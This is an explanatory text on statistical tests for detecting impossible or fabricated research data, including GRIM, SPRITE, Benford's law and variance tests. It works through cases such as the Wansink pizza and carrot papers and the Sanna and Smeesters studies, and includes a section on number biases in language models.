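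Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. Eight authors sent data and a ninth checked the numbers for them. All nine articles contained reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind that GRIM detects.

Most of the causes were mundane. In six of the nine articles, wrong group sizes or missing answers explained at least some of the impossible means. One author had excluded five more people from a group than the article said. Another article's methods section began with the wrong number of participants. A third team said it had lost its final data file in "a number of computer crashes".

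Some errors were more serious. In one article, an Excel formula selected the wrong cells, so the second group's average included the first group's mean and SD as if they were two more participants' scores. Brown and Heathers thought another article probably deserved retraction. Their preprint says two of the articles needed extensive corrections, while the published version, *The GRIM Test*, says three. Brown and Heathers had also made a mistake, treating a scale with several items as a single question.

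The nine articles show that GRIM finds real errors, but not how often an impossible mean points to fabrication. Of the other 12 authors, five refused to share their data, two never replied, one could no longer be reached, and four agreed to share but did not. Anyone who had invented data would have had a strong reason not to share it. GRIM pass rates in retracted papers are better evidence on that question of fabrication.

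### The pizza papers

In 2016, Brian Wansink, the head of the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, wrote a blog post about how several of his articles came about. Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nicholas Brown looked up the articles and noticed inconsistent numbers. Four of the articles described diners at an Italian lunch buffet who had received a flyer that let them eat for either $4 or $8, and who then answered questions about the pizza and about how full or guilty they felt. When the three asked for the data, the lab's communications specialist suggested that they run the study again themselves.

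*Statistical heartburn* used the printed tables of four articles to check their statistics and found roughly 150 inconsistencies. More than 50 of these were means, percentages and SDs flagged by GRIM and GRIMMER. Statcheck reported no errors in the articles, but it could not read most of the tests.

Some of these are easy to verify. One table gives means of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten diners, but the mean of ten whole numbers cannot have more than one decimal place. In another column, 18 diners' ratings of how guilty they felt have a mean of 3.44 and an SD of 2.47. The mean is possible, since 62/18 rounds to 3.44. But an SD of 2.47 would require the squares of the ratings to add up to 317, which is odd. This is impossible because whole numbers with an even sum, here 62, always have squares with an even sum. Allard uses this mean and SD as his worked example.

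The group sizes were also inconsistent. The columns of that table add up to 89 diners, while the article reports 95. The degrees of freedom imply 87 diners in one test and 86 in another. The critics worked out from a companion article about the same buffet that six people had paid $4 and eaten exactly two slices, but the table lists 18. Wrong group sizes could therefore explain many of the impossible means, but the articles didn't show which sizes were right.

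The lab released the data in April 2017. In *Statistical infarction*, Anaya et al. (2017) call this the first public release of a data set after such flags. They found "no evidence of fabrication" but a worrying number of missing, unusual and logically impossible responses, and they recommended that the journals retract all four articles.

According to Anaya, the lab's report made it seem that most of the impossible values came from missing answers, which had made the groups smaller than stated. Anaya objected in the comments under the blog post *Pizzagate gets even more ridiculous* that many groups were larger than stated in the articles, which missing answers cannot explain. According to the post, the data came from October to December 2007, although three of the articles had placed the study in spring. Anaya and his colleagues admitted some mistakes in their own first list.

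In April 2017, Cornell said that the alleged errors in the four articles were not scientific misconduct. In September 2018, after an investigation of more than a year, it reached a different conclusion about Wansink's work as a whole. KBZK's *celebrated food researcher to step down after research is questioned* (2018) quotes the provost's statement that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including "misreporting of research data", problematic statistical techniques, failure to preserve results and inappropriate authorship. Wansink resigned. The same week, the medical journal JAMA retracted six of his studies, none of them about the pizza buffet, because he had not kept the original data and Cornell could not vouch for the results (KPBS, 2018).

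Critics had examined the lab's other work because of the flags in the pizza papers, and they soon found problems in dozens of publications. But the provost's list does not mention fabrication.

### Where false flags come from

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* sets out five conditions for a valid GRIM test. The data must be whole numbers, the reported mean must be their plain average, and the checker must know the group size, the number of decimal places and the rounding rule. Breaking the first condition is the most serious mistake, because a GRIM failure has no value as evidence when the data are not whole numbers.

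Both kinds of data can appear in the same paper. The article discusses a depression study that reported a mean symptom checklist score of 56.47 for ten patients. The checklist total is normally a whole number, so this mean is impossible if all ten patients completed it. The study also used a quality-of-life index. If the answers to that index were weighted or rescaled, GRIM would not apply, and an apparent failure would only mean that the checker had misunderstood the score. The same mistake can happen with pain ratings marked on a line and with the length of a pregnancy.

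Missing answers are harder to deal with because papers often don't report them. A cautious checker can try slightly smaller sample sizes before calling a mean impossible, but this makes the test much weaker. With 28 people, GRIM rejects 72% of random two-decimal means. If the checker also accepts any mean that is possible with 27, 26 or 25 people, the share falls to 26%.

If a person skips one item of a three-item scale, software may average the two remaining answers, which can give that person a score ending in .5 when everyone else's scores are multiples of a third. The group mean can then fall between the values possible under GRIM. Brown and Heathers found this in only one of their data sets.

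Sometimes a paper gives only the total number of participants. The scrutiny documentation describes a study, examined by Bauer and Francis in 2021, that reported means of 5.3 and 4.71 for two groups with 40 people between them. With 20 people in each group, 4.71 is impossible. Bauer and Francis found that both means are possible if the groups had 23 and 17 members. The scrutiny package finds two more possible splits, 19 and 21 or 16 and 24, but these work only if the first mean was rounded to one decimal. If 5.3 stands for 5.30, only the split of 23 and 17 works.

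Rounding twice can also produce an impossible value. In one of the data sets that Brown and Heathers received, the statistics program SPSS displayed 8.4448 as 8.445, and the author then rounded this to 8.45 instead of 8.44. They found no other data set in which rounding caused an impossible mean.

The printed t can help identify a typing error. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, and the software reports t(86) = 2.31. If the author then types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the mean fails GRIM, and recalculating t from the printed means gives 3.36. The mismatch suggests the mistake happened after the analysis. If the printed t agrees with an impossible mean, a typing error after the analysis is unlikely. The group size or the data may be wrong, or someone may have made up the means and entered them into an online calculator.

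In the pig experiment, the t of 3.56 agrees with the two impossible means. In the story behind the experiment, the researchers raised one mean by 0.40 and lowered the other by 0.40 to get a significant result. The preprint also gives the means they should have reported, 4.79 for the 28 Kool-Aid drinkers and 4.27 for the 27 water drinkers. But 115/27 rounds to 4.26 and 116/27 to 4.30, so 4.27 fails GRIM too.

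## Reconstructing possible data sets with SPRITE

A mean and an SD can pass GRIM and GRIMMER even when only very strange answers could have produced them. Those two tests work well as first filters, but they don't show what the answers might have been. SPRITE searches for data sets that match a given mean, SD, sample size and range of allowed values. The user can then judge whether real people would answer that way.

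Heathers described SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) in March 2017 in *Introducing SPRITE and the Case of the Carthorse Child* on HackerNoon. He and his colleagues published a preprint about the method in 2018.

### Moving answers in pairs

Heathers explains SPRITE with a story about a dishonest researcher. Twenty people rate carrots from 1 to 7, and all of them answer 3, so the mean is 3 and the SD is zero. The researcher wants more varied answers but has already told a colleague the mean, so whenever he raises one answer by a point, he lowers another by a point. The first pair of changes gives eighteen 3s, a 2 and a 4, with an SD of 0.32. After many more changes, the answers run from 1 to 7 and the SD is 1.56, but the mean is still exactly 3.

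SPRITE automates this procedure:

1. Start with any set of allowed values that has the right mean.
2. Calculate the SD. If it rounds to the printed SD, save the data set.
3. If the SD is too small, pick two values and move them one step further apart. If it is too large, move two values closer together. No value may leave the range.
4. Repeat until the SD matches or the program reaches its limit on moves, then start again to look for another solution.

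The effect of each move is easy to calculate. Raising an answer x by one and lowering an answer y by one changes the sum of the squared answers by

(x + 1)² − x² + (y − 1)² − y² = 2(x − y + 1)

The spread grows if x is at least as large as y and shrinks if x is smaller than y by two or more. The sum of squares always changes by an even number, so the search is consistent with the odd-or-even rule behind GRIMMER.

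Heathers's program typically found a data set with a mean of 3.00 and an SD of 1.56 in about seven milliseconds, so a checker can collect hundreds of solutions quickly. The R package *rsprite2* also handles multi-item scales and lets the user restrict how often a particular answer occurs.

### The largest possible standard deviation

Some SDs are impossible on a given scale, and a formula can rule them out without any search. Let a and b be the lowest and highest allowed answers, and let m be the mean of n answers. Every answer x lies between a and b, so (b − x)(x − a) cannot be negative. Multiplying out the brackets gives

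x² ≤ (a + b)x − ab

Adding this up over all n answers and subtracting nm² from both sides gives a limit on the sum of squared deviations from the mean:

Σ(x − m)² ≤ n(b − m)(m − a)

The two sides are equal only if every answer is either the lowest or the highest on the scale. Yes-or-no data always meet this condition, which is why DEBIT can calculate the exact SD from the mean.

Suppose 20 customers rate a restaurant from 1 to 7 in whole numbers and the mean is 6.00. The sum of squared deviations can be at most 20 × 1 × 5 = 100, so the SD cannot exceed √(100/19), or about 2.29. Reaching that limit would require every rating to be 1 or 7, but no such mix of 20 ratings averages 6. The largest possible SD is 2.20, from sixteen 7s, one 5 and three 1s.

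An SD of 2.00 is possible, but only if at least one customer was very unhappy and answered 1 or 2. It requires a sum of squared deviations of 19 × 2.00² = 76. If nobody had answered below 3, the sum could be at most 20 × 1 × 3 = 60 and the SD at most 1.78.

If we ignore who gave which answer, 282 different sets of 20 answers have a mean of 6.00, and only two of them have an SD that rounds to 2.00.

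| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers in the first data set | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Customers in the second data set | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

In both, 15 customers gave the top rating and at least one gave the bottom rating. Customers could well be this divided about a restaurant, so the SD is not suspicious in itself. But if the paper also said that nobody had answered 1, the numbers would be inconsistent. The formula alone would not reveal this, because it allows an SD of up to 2.05 when the lowest answer is 2.

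Readers can infer much less about the answers from most summary statistics. Heathers's mean of 3.00 and SD of 1.56 fit 77 different data sets of 20 answers. Some contain two 7s, while others contain no answer above 5.

### Listing every solution

SPRITE finds solutions at random, while other programs list them all. Wood (2018), in *CORVIDS*, describes one that she wrote with Sean Wilner. It treats the number of people who gave each answer as an unknown. For the restaurant, with n₁ customers answering 1, n₂ answering 2 and so on, the sample size, mean and SD give three equations:

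n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ + n₅ + n₆ + n₇ = 20

n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ + 4n₄ + 5n₅ + 6n₆ + 7n₇ = 120

n₁ + 4n₂ + 9n₃ + 16n₄ + 25n₅ + 36n₆ + 49n₇ = 796

The last total is the 76 from the SD plus 20 × 6². The unknowns must be whole numbers, which makes these Diophantine equations (the D in CORVIDS). The program finds one solution and the swaps that lead from it to all the others. For example, replacing two 5s, a 3 and a 1 with a 6, a 4 and two 2s turns the second data set in the table into the first. Each group of four answers adds up to 14, and the squares in each group add up to 60, so the mean and SD stay the same. To allow for rounding, CORVIDS repeats the calculation for every mean and SD within a tolerance the user sets.

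Wood tried CORVIDS on a street experiment that scored pedestrians' behaviour from 1 to 3. The researcher had shared his raw data, so she could check the result. For the first of the six conditions, CORVIDS found only one solution, which was correct. There was only one because a three-point scale has three unknowns, and three equations are enough to determine them. A seven-point scale has seven unknowns, so several solutions usually remain.

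CORVIDS can be very slow on longer scales and larger samples. Nathanael Larigaldie wrote a faster exhaustive algorithm called CLOSURE, which the *unsum* package (Jung, 2026) makes available in R. In one demonstration, *unsum* lists 5,359 possible data sets for 130 responses on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9. On average, 88% of the responses in these data sets are 1s or 5s, and the share is still about 84% in the least polarised ones. If a paper reported these statistics but said that most people were neutral, the contradiction would be a serious problem.

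Exhaustive listing is better whenever it finishes in a reasonable time. SPRITE is still useful for large samples and wide ranges, where there are too many possible data sets to list.

### Missed solutions and unlikely ones

SPRITE may fail to find a solution even when one exists. Suppose the search for the restaurant data reaches sixteen 7s and four 2s. The SD is 2.05, and no single move brings it to the target of 2.00. Lowering a 7 and raising a 2 reduces the SD to 1.95, while the only other move, raising one 2 and lowering another, increases it to 2.08. From 1.95, the next move may produce a solution or return the SD to 2.05. If the program reaches its move limit before finding a solution, it reports a failure even though two solutions exist.

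If an exhaustive search finds no data set that matches the reported statistics, this proves that they are inconsistent, as long as the checker has entered the right sample size, scale and rounding. Likewise, a reported SD is impossible if it exceeds the maximum calculated with the formula for the largest SD.

The solutions a program finds are also not equally likely to be the real data. A random search reaches some data sets more easily than others, so a shape may turn up often in its results only because it is easy to reach. A complete list avoids that problem but counts every data set once, however likely it is. The first restaurant data set can be distributed among 20 named customers in 930,240 ways and the second in 465,120 ways. If customers chose their answers independently and every answer were equally common, the first data set would be twice as likely as the second. But dissatisfied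 customers may prefer the lowest rating. If a 1 were four times as common as each answer from 2 to 6, the second would be twice as likely as the first.

It is therefore safest to rely on what all the solutions share, such as the fifteen 7s. Neither the average of the solutions nor their most common shape is an estimate of the original data. The maintainer of the CLOSURE package now urges caution about conclusions from both methods, because researchers have not yet properly validated either method.

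All three programs also reconstruct one variable at a time, so they can't show whether the customer who answered 1 had waited longest for a table. In *Text2Tabular*, Gottal and Matthes (2026) try to rebuild whole tables. A language model extracts the statistics from a paper, and their program generates columns with the reported correlations, then adjusts the columns to fit the reported test results. They want realistic substitute data for research, and they say summary statistics alone can never reproduce the original data exactly. That is true of a whole table, but Wood's example shows that a single column can be recovered exactly.

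### The child with sixty carrots

Heathers's first published case came from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab. In 2012, Brian Wansink and three colleagues reported that children ate more vegetables when the vegetables had attractive names, such as "X-Ray Vision Carrots". Jordan Anaya had already noticed that the carrot counts in the table were inconsistent. In one group, the children took 17.1 carrots on average but ate 11.3 and left 6.7, a total of 18.0. In an interview, Wansink suggested that some carrots had been dropped or thrown, but that would make the total smaller than the number taken.

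Heathers looked at a different column, for the 45 children in the control group, whose carrots had no special name. They had taken an average of 19.4 carrots each, with an SD of 19.9. He used SPRITE to generate 500 data sets with this mean and SD and no negative values, and recorded the largest portion in each. The results suggested that at least one child had taken about 60 carrots. Heathers bought some baby carrots and found that 60 small ones weighed about three quarters of a pound and 60 large ones more than a pound.

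The formula for the largest SD gives a firmer but less dramatic result. With a lowest value of zero, it requires

44 × 19.9² ≤ 45 × (b − 19.4) × 19.4

so the largest portion, b, must be at least 39.4. Some child must therefore have taken about 40 carrots, whatever the other portions were. A maximum of 40 would mean that nearly half the children took about that many and most of the others took none. The figure of 60 is what SPRITE's random data sets tended to contain, and the printed numbers do not require it. Heathers himself warned that SPRITE could be wrong or that "I might have made a bad assumption".

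On 1 February 2018, the lab replied with a correction, which Retraction Watch's *Caught Our Notice* (2018) excerpts. Wansink and his colleagues said the children were preschoolers aged 3 to 5, not schoolchildren aged 8 to 11. They had drafted the paper about three years after collecting the data, when the staff involved had left, and the file they used did not give the children's ages. They also changed the table, but maintained that the mistakes "do not change the general conclusion of the paper".

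The correction also described the vegetables as matchstick carrots, which are about a quarter of the size of baby carrots. Sixty of them equal about 15 baby carrots, which is a lot for a preschooler but not absurd. Heathers's calculation could therefore be right about the number of carrots but misleading about the size of the meal. The correction also changed the size of the control group from 45 children to 64, so one of the numbers he had entered no longer matched the reported one.

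The journal retracted the paper later that month because of its grant acknowledgement rather than the carrots. One of the study's funders had asked for a change to the acknowledgement, and the editors decided a second correction would be too confusing. According to BuzzFeed News' *An Ivy League Food Scientist Has Retracted Yet Another Study*, the editors still believed the errors were inadvertent and "not fatal to the validity of the findings". The editor, Eduardo Franco, accepted part of the blame in Retraction Watch's *After “considerable intellectual agony,” journal retracts Wansink paper* (2018). In 2012 the journal had asked for a much shorter manuscript, which forced the team to leave out details of its methods.

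In the data file that the lab released with the correction, 17 of the 21 control-group children at one school had taken exactly 10 carrots, and all 12 children in another group there had taken exactly 20. No one could have found this pattern from a mean or SD. Someone may have counted each spoonful as ten, since notes in the file describe some portions as "pre-served". If so, the numbers at this school reflected how adults had served the carrots rather than how many the children wanted.

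## Leading and final digits

Checkers use digit tests to find patterns in large sets of numbers, such as too many round values. One test compares the first digits with the frequencies predicted by Benford's law. The other checks whether each digit from 0 to 9 appears about equally often as the last digit.

### Benford's law

In 1881, the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of logarithm tables, which covered numbers starting with 1, were more worn than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford found the same preference for low first digits in more than 20 data sets in 1938, as Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) recount in *Benford's Curse*. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that start with the digit d is

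P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9.

Steady growth shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a town of 1,000 people grows by 10% a year. It takes 7.3 years to reach 2,000, because it has to double, but only 1.1 years to grow from 9,000 to 10,000. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 24.2 years, so the population starts with a 1 for 30% of that time. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from d to d + 1 is log₁₀((d + 1)/d), which is the same formula. Numbers spread evenly along that scale over several powers of ten therefore follow the law.

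Under Benford's Law, the expected shares of the digits differ less in later positions. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) gives shares for the second digit that fall from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9. By the fourth digit, the shares are practically even, ranging only from 10.02% to 9.98%.

### Counting last digits

The final-digit test needs numbers whose last digit nobody can control. A Coulter counter, for example, counts cells as they pass through a narrow opening. When a sample contains thousands of cells, no researcher can prepare it precisely enough to make the count end in 3 instead of 8.

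Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, obtained 360 such counts from an outside laboratory. If all ten digits were equally common in the last place, each would appear 36 times.

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed | 34 | 38 | 45 | 35 | 32 | 42 | 31 | 35 | 35 | 33 |
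| Difference from 36 | −2 | 2 | 9 | −1 | −4 | 6 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Difference squared | 4 | 4 | 81 | 1 | 16 | 36 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The chi-square statistic divides each squared difference by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 178/36 = 4.9

The test has nine degrees of freedom because the ten counts must add up to 360. Chance alone would produce a χ² above 16.9 only 5% of the time and one of at least 4.9 about 84% of the time, so these last digits are unremarkable.

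The calculation for Benford's law is the same except for the expected counts. Of 360 numbers, about 108 should start with 1 and about 16 with 9. Nine possible first digits give eight degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 15.5.

### Which numbers qualify

Benford's law suits data that span several powers of ten and have many small values and a few large ones, such as river lengths or fishery catches. It doesn't suit adult heights in centimetres, nearly all of which start with 1, or measurements with an imposed maximum. The second digit sometimes follows the law when the first cannot. Eckhartt and Ruxton suggest testing at least 200 numbers as a rule of thumb. They warn that with more than about 3,000, a test may reject data that depart only trivially from the law.

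The final-digit test works over a narrower range of values, but only if the measurements are fine and nobody has rounded them.

Most psychology scales meet neither set of conditions. A rating from 1 to 7 has a single digit and can never start with 8 or 9. Averaging the ratings doesn't help much, because the means have the granularity that GRIM relies on. The mean of 20 whole-number ratings is always a multiple of 0.05, so to two decimals it ends in 0 or 5. With 25 ratings, the mean is a multiple of 0.04 and the last digit is always even. A table of such means would fail a final-digit test badly even if the data were genuine.

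Tables of percentages have similar problems. Percentages cannot exceed 100, and those in a single table are often close together. In a sample of 40 people, every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, so it ends in .0 or .5. Many percentages also come in pairs, such as 62% who agree and 38% who don't. The first determines the second, which violates the chi-square test's assumption that the numbers are independent. Few papers also report as many as 200 suitable numbers of any kind.

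### The technician's cell counts

Pitt and Hill had far more data than appears in a published paper. One of them belonged to a radiation biology laboratory where a technician's results had raised concerns. They copied the numbers from the laboratory's notebooks and compared the technician's with those of nine colleagues, who had used the same Coulter counter and similar procedures, and with data from three outside laboratories.

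The analysis also covered colony counts. After exposing cells to radiation, the researchers put samples in three dishes, waited about a week and counted the colonies by hand. The average of the three counts was the result that mattered. Someone who wanted a particular average could write it down as one of the counts, then add and subtract roughly equal amounts to get the other two. One row in the technician's notebook has counts of 93, 100 and 86, which average 93.

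| | Technician | Nine colleagues | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulter counts | 5,155 | 2,942 | |
| χ² for their last digits | 456.4 | 16.0 | Below 16.9 in 95% of cases |
| Coulter counts with two equal final digits | 12.3% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Colony triples that contain their own average | 690 of 1,343 | 109 of 572 | About 220 and 108 |

Of the technician's Coulter counts, 730 ended in 2 and only 335 in 4. The expected numbers in the last row come from a model in which the three counts vary randomly around a common average. The colleagues' data fit that model almost exactly, but the technician's total was 35 standard deviations above the expected number.

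The larger sample can't explain the difference, although it makes any unevenness easier to detect. With the same digit shares, 314 of the technician's counts would still give an average χ² of about 37. A sample of 50 would average about 13 and would usually pass, which is why a checker needs a few hundred numbers. Pitt and Hill state that all 100,000 random samples of 314 counts failed at a significance level of .00001. Their table contradicts this, since that level requires a χ² above 39, more than the average of about 37.

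The table's digit counts for the technician's colonies add up to 4,085, not the printed 3,501. The printed χ² is correct for 4,085, so only the total is wrong. The last digits of the colleagues' colony counts are so even (χ² = 1.65) that chance would produce digits at least this even only about once in 250 times. Nobody suspected the colleagues, and a result that rare will sometimes turn up when a checker runs many tests.

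The comparison with colleagues is the strongest evidence, because a quirk of the counter should have affected everyone who used it. Few of the colleagues were running experiments at the same time as the technician, and the investigators had noticed the patterns in some of his data before they tested the rest, but neither weakness comes close to explaining anomalies this large. In 2013, Pitt and Hill concluded that the data were not genuine. The later journal version, *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data*, concludes only that the technician did not obtain the data "in the same manner" as his colleagues. The digits support the later conclusion better, because they can't show how he obtained the data.

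### Trying Benford's law on retracted papers

Eckhartt and Ruxton tested five data sets on animal behaviour, containing measurements such as how long a fish takes to leave a refuge. Journals had retracted the articles behind two of the data sets, both about spiders, because of irregularities in the data. Nobody had publicly questioned the other three. A chi-square test based only on the average digit flagged both retracted data sets and none of the others. The ordinary version, which compares every digit, also flagged the first digits of one unretracted data set. The retracted files contained unexplained duplicate values, so the test may have detected copying rather than a person's preference for certain digits.

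False alarms were much more common in a 2017 comparison of anaesthesia articles from Japan. All 12 fraudulent articles, which were by a single author, violated Benford's law, but so did seven of 13 articles by other authors, a false positive rate of 54% if those 13 were genuine. At these rates, testing 1,000 papers of which 20 are fabricated would flag all 20 along with about 528 genuine ones.

*Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law* (Horton, Krishna Kumar and Wood, 2020) studied James Hunton, an accounting professor with 37 retracted papers. It compared the first digits in his papers with those in other authors' papers, matched by journal, year and method. On average, Hunton's retracted papers departed further from Benford's law than the matched papers did. A model of how closely each paper should follow the law flagged 24 of the retracted papers (70%) and 11 of his 18 unretracted ones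 (61%). Hunton's university considered all his work there suspect, so the 11 may be correct detections, or the flags may reflect something else about the kind of papers he wrote. The difference persisted when his papers were compared with his co-authors' other papers, which makes the second explanation less likely.

Schüpfer (2012), in *Vom Finanz- zum Wissenschaftsbetrug* ("From financial to scientific fraud"), reports a smaller trial with one fake planted among conference abstracts. The 1,800 numbers in 77 submitted abstracts followed Benford's law as a group, but the numbers in the fake did not. The abstracts averaged only about 23 numbers each, and detecting one fake is little evidence of how many others the test would detect.

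Diekmann's *Not the First Digit!* (2007) had already raised the more basic objection that people who invent numbers may produce a reasonable mix of first digits without trying, so checkers should look at the second and later digits. In 2010, he and Jann added that the test is valid only if genuine data follow the law and fabricated data do not. In the anaesthesia comparison, the genuine data fit the law poorly. It is also doubtful that fabricated data reliably depart from the law, since digit tests did no better than chance in an experiment with data that researchers had invented on request.

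Horton and colleagues see Benford's law as a way to detect fabricated data, because a forger would have to produce both the desired results and natural-looking digits. That is hard by hand but much easier with software.

### The numbers that language models pick

People have favourite numbers. In an informal poll of about 9,000 American students, the most popular choice between 1 and 10 was 7. In another, 200,000 participants choosing between 1 and 100 favoured numbers containing a 7 and avoided multiples of ten. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, cites both polls and finds similar biases in language models. He sent 75,600 requests for a random number to six models, in seven languages. The answers were strongly skewed towards 7 for the range 1 to 10, and the most frequent answers for 1 to 100 included 37, 47 and 73.

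*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same kind of bias in language models. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, one model answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. Testing the last digits of those answers against a uniform distribution would give a χ² of more than 1,000. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, including 1.

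A forger would more likely ask a model for a whole table at once than for one number at a time, and models do slightly better at that. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When the models wrote 1,000 numbers in a single response, the median pass rate was 7%. When they wrote one number per request, ten of the 11 failed on every distribution.

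First digits may be less revealing. Shao and colleagues found that the digits in a large collection of training text roughly follow Benford's law, and that open models write too many small digits when they answer arithmetic questions. If models do the same when they invent measurements, their first digits could look more natural than those a person invents. This is a guess, because these experiments measured number picking and arithmetic, and apparently no published study has examined the digits in research results that models have made up.

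The habit largely disappears when the model writes code to draw the numbers. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini models allowed to run code always called a standard Python random-number function. Coronado-Blázquez ran the same function for comparison, and its output passed the chi-square test for evenness that the language models had failed. Code may not be necessary, since *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that leads models through arithmetic steps and brings their numbers closer to the intended distribution.

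The forger still has to choose the right distribution. Whole numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 999 start with each digit from 1 to 9 11.1% of the time, which violates Benford's law. Drawing their logarithms evenly over the same range produces numbers that follow the law closely. Some fake clinical data sets made with ChatGPT have been detectable from their last digits, but a model can also copy the quirks of real equipment. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) gave ChatGPT recordings of the background noise from a common laboratory amplifier, and it generated new noise with the same mix of frequencies. They warn that older statistical checks may not be enough to catch such data.

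Simulated data can pass a final-digit test that real data fail. If a program draws blood pressures from a bell curve and rounds them to the nearest unit, each final digit will appear about equally often. A nurse's genuine readings, rounded to the nearest ten, would fail the test because they all end in zero.

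## Numbers that vary too little

A table with natural-looking digits can still be implausible if its groups are too similar. Random samples from the same population differ, and people tend to underestimate by how much. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, attributes this to belief in the "law of small numbers", the idea that even a small sample should closely resemble its population. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this belief in 1971. Someone who invents scores for six groups that should perform equally well is likely to give all six nearly the same average.

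Variance tests look for this mistake by comparing how much the reported numbers differ between groups with how much random sampling would make them differ.

### Standard deviations that agree

Suppose several groups of 15 people come from a population with a true SD of 25. Each group's SD will miss 25 by some amount. For bell-shaped data, the typical size of the miss (the standard error of the SD) is about

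SD / √(2(n − 1)) = 25 / √28 = 4.7

SDs of 21, 24 and 30 would therefore not be unusual. Three SDs would fall within 0.2 of one another only about once in 2,000 tries, and four would do so only about once in 100,000.

Simonsohn built a test on this principle after reading a 2011 paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, who reported that people behave more kindly in high places. In one experiment, participants climbed onto a theatre stage, went down into the orchestra pit or stayed on the level. They then poured hot sauce for another person to taste. The average amounts for the three groups of 15 ranged from about 40 to 86 grams, but their SDs were 24.58, 25.09 and 25.65.

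The test has three steps:

1. Calculate the SD of the reported SDs, which here is 0.54.
2. Divide it by the standard error of an SD. Simonsohn used the slightly simpler formula SD/√(2n), which gives 4.58. The ratio, which he calls Ψ, is 11.7%.
3. Simulate the study many times with random samples and count how often the SDs are at least this similar.

Only 1.3% of 100,000 simulated studies had SDs as close as Sanna's. The simulation is easy to check, because the chance for three groups of equal size is roughly 1 − e^(−Ψ²), which gives 1.4%. The paper's other two experiments had probabilities of 5.3% and 2.6%. None of these results alone would justify an accusation, but when Simonsohn averaged Ψ over all three experiments, only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had an average as low.

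The simulation assumed that all three groups had the same true SD. This assumption favored Sanna, because if the true SDs differed, the reported ones should have differed even more.

It also assumed bell-shaped data, which matters more. The general formula for the standard error of an SD is SD × √((κ − 1)/4n), where κ, the kurtosis, depends on the shape of the distribution and is 3 for a bell curve. If the amounts of sauce were spread evenly over a range, κ would be 1.8, the standard error would fall to 2.9, and the chance of SDs this similar would rise to about 3.4%. Evenly split yes-or-no answers have a κ of 1 and their SDs hardly vary, so a checker who used Simonsohn's test on them would flag honest data.

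With Sanna's raw data, Simonsohn could drop the assumption. He drew simulated samples from the participants' own scores, a method called bootstrapping, which preserves the shape of the data. The probability for the same three measures was .00083, several times higher than before but still tiny. Adding a mood measure lowered it to .00011. The ranges were also too similar, because the most extreme scores in small samples usually vary a great deal. In one experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest score was 10 in every group, and in another it was 76, 76 and 74.

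Simonsohn had run the test because the SDs already looked odd to him. Anyone who searches enough papers will find strange coincidences, so he checked others. In an earlier paper by Sanna, with six to nine groups per experiment, the probability of SDs that similar was below one in 58 billion. Across Sanna's papers, all 17 sets of two or three groups had a Ψ of 25% or less, compared with four of 39 sets from other authors. Random sampling should produce a Ψ that low about 6% of the time with three groups and 20% with two, so the other authors' results were consistent with chance.

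The public record on Sanna is thin. According to a *Nature* article quoted in Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2012), his previous university did not release the results of its review, and the University of Michigan would not explain his departure in May 2012. Press coverage collected in Stanford University's *Lawrence Sanna* includes a report of his eighth retraction, in January 2013, although some accounts list only five. Simonsohn's draft called its two cases fraud, but the abstract of the journal version, *Just Post It*, calls them "suspected fraud", which is more accurate for Sanna.

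### Means that agree

The other case concerned the means in an experiment that Dirk Smeesters and a junior colleague published in 2011. The 169 participants received instructions in a red, blue or white folder, wrote about Kate Moss, Albert Einstein, a model or a professor, and then answered 20 general-knowledge questions. The theory predicted high scores in six of the twelve conditions and low scores in the other six.

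| Prediction | Mean number of correct answers in each condition |
|---|---|
| Low | 9.07, 9.43, 9.43, 9.56, 9.64, 9.78 |
| High | 11.43, 11.71, 11.77, 11.85, 12.00, 12.07 |

Each condition had about 14 people, whose scores had an SD of about 2.8, so each mean had a standard error of about 0.75. Even if every condition had exactly the same effect, the means in each row should have an SD of roughly 0.75. The SDs of the means were 0.24 and 0.23. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced means this similar.

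The raw data had a second anomaly. The most common score in each condition occurred only two or three times, as if someone had avoided repeating scores. Of 100,000 bootstrapped data sets, 21 had scores spread as evenly. The two anomalies were nearly unrelated in the simulations, and no simulation produced both.

In another Smeesters study, participants said how much they would pay for each of two almost identical T-shirts. People who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other (a correlation of −.67). When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation was .80. Real shoppers also favor round prices, but only about a fifth of the prices in Smeesters's data were multiples of five, as random numbers would be.

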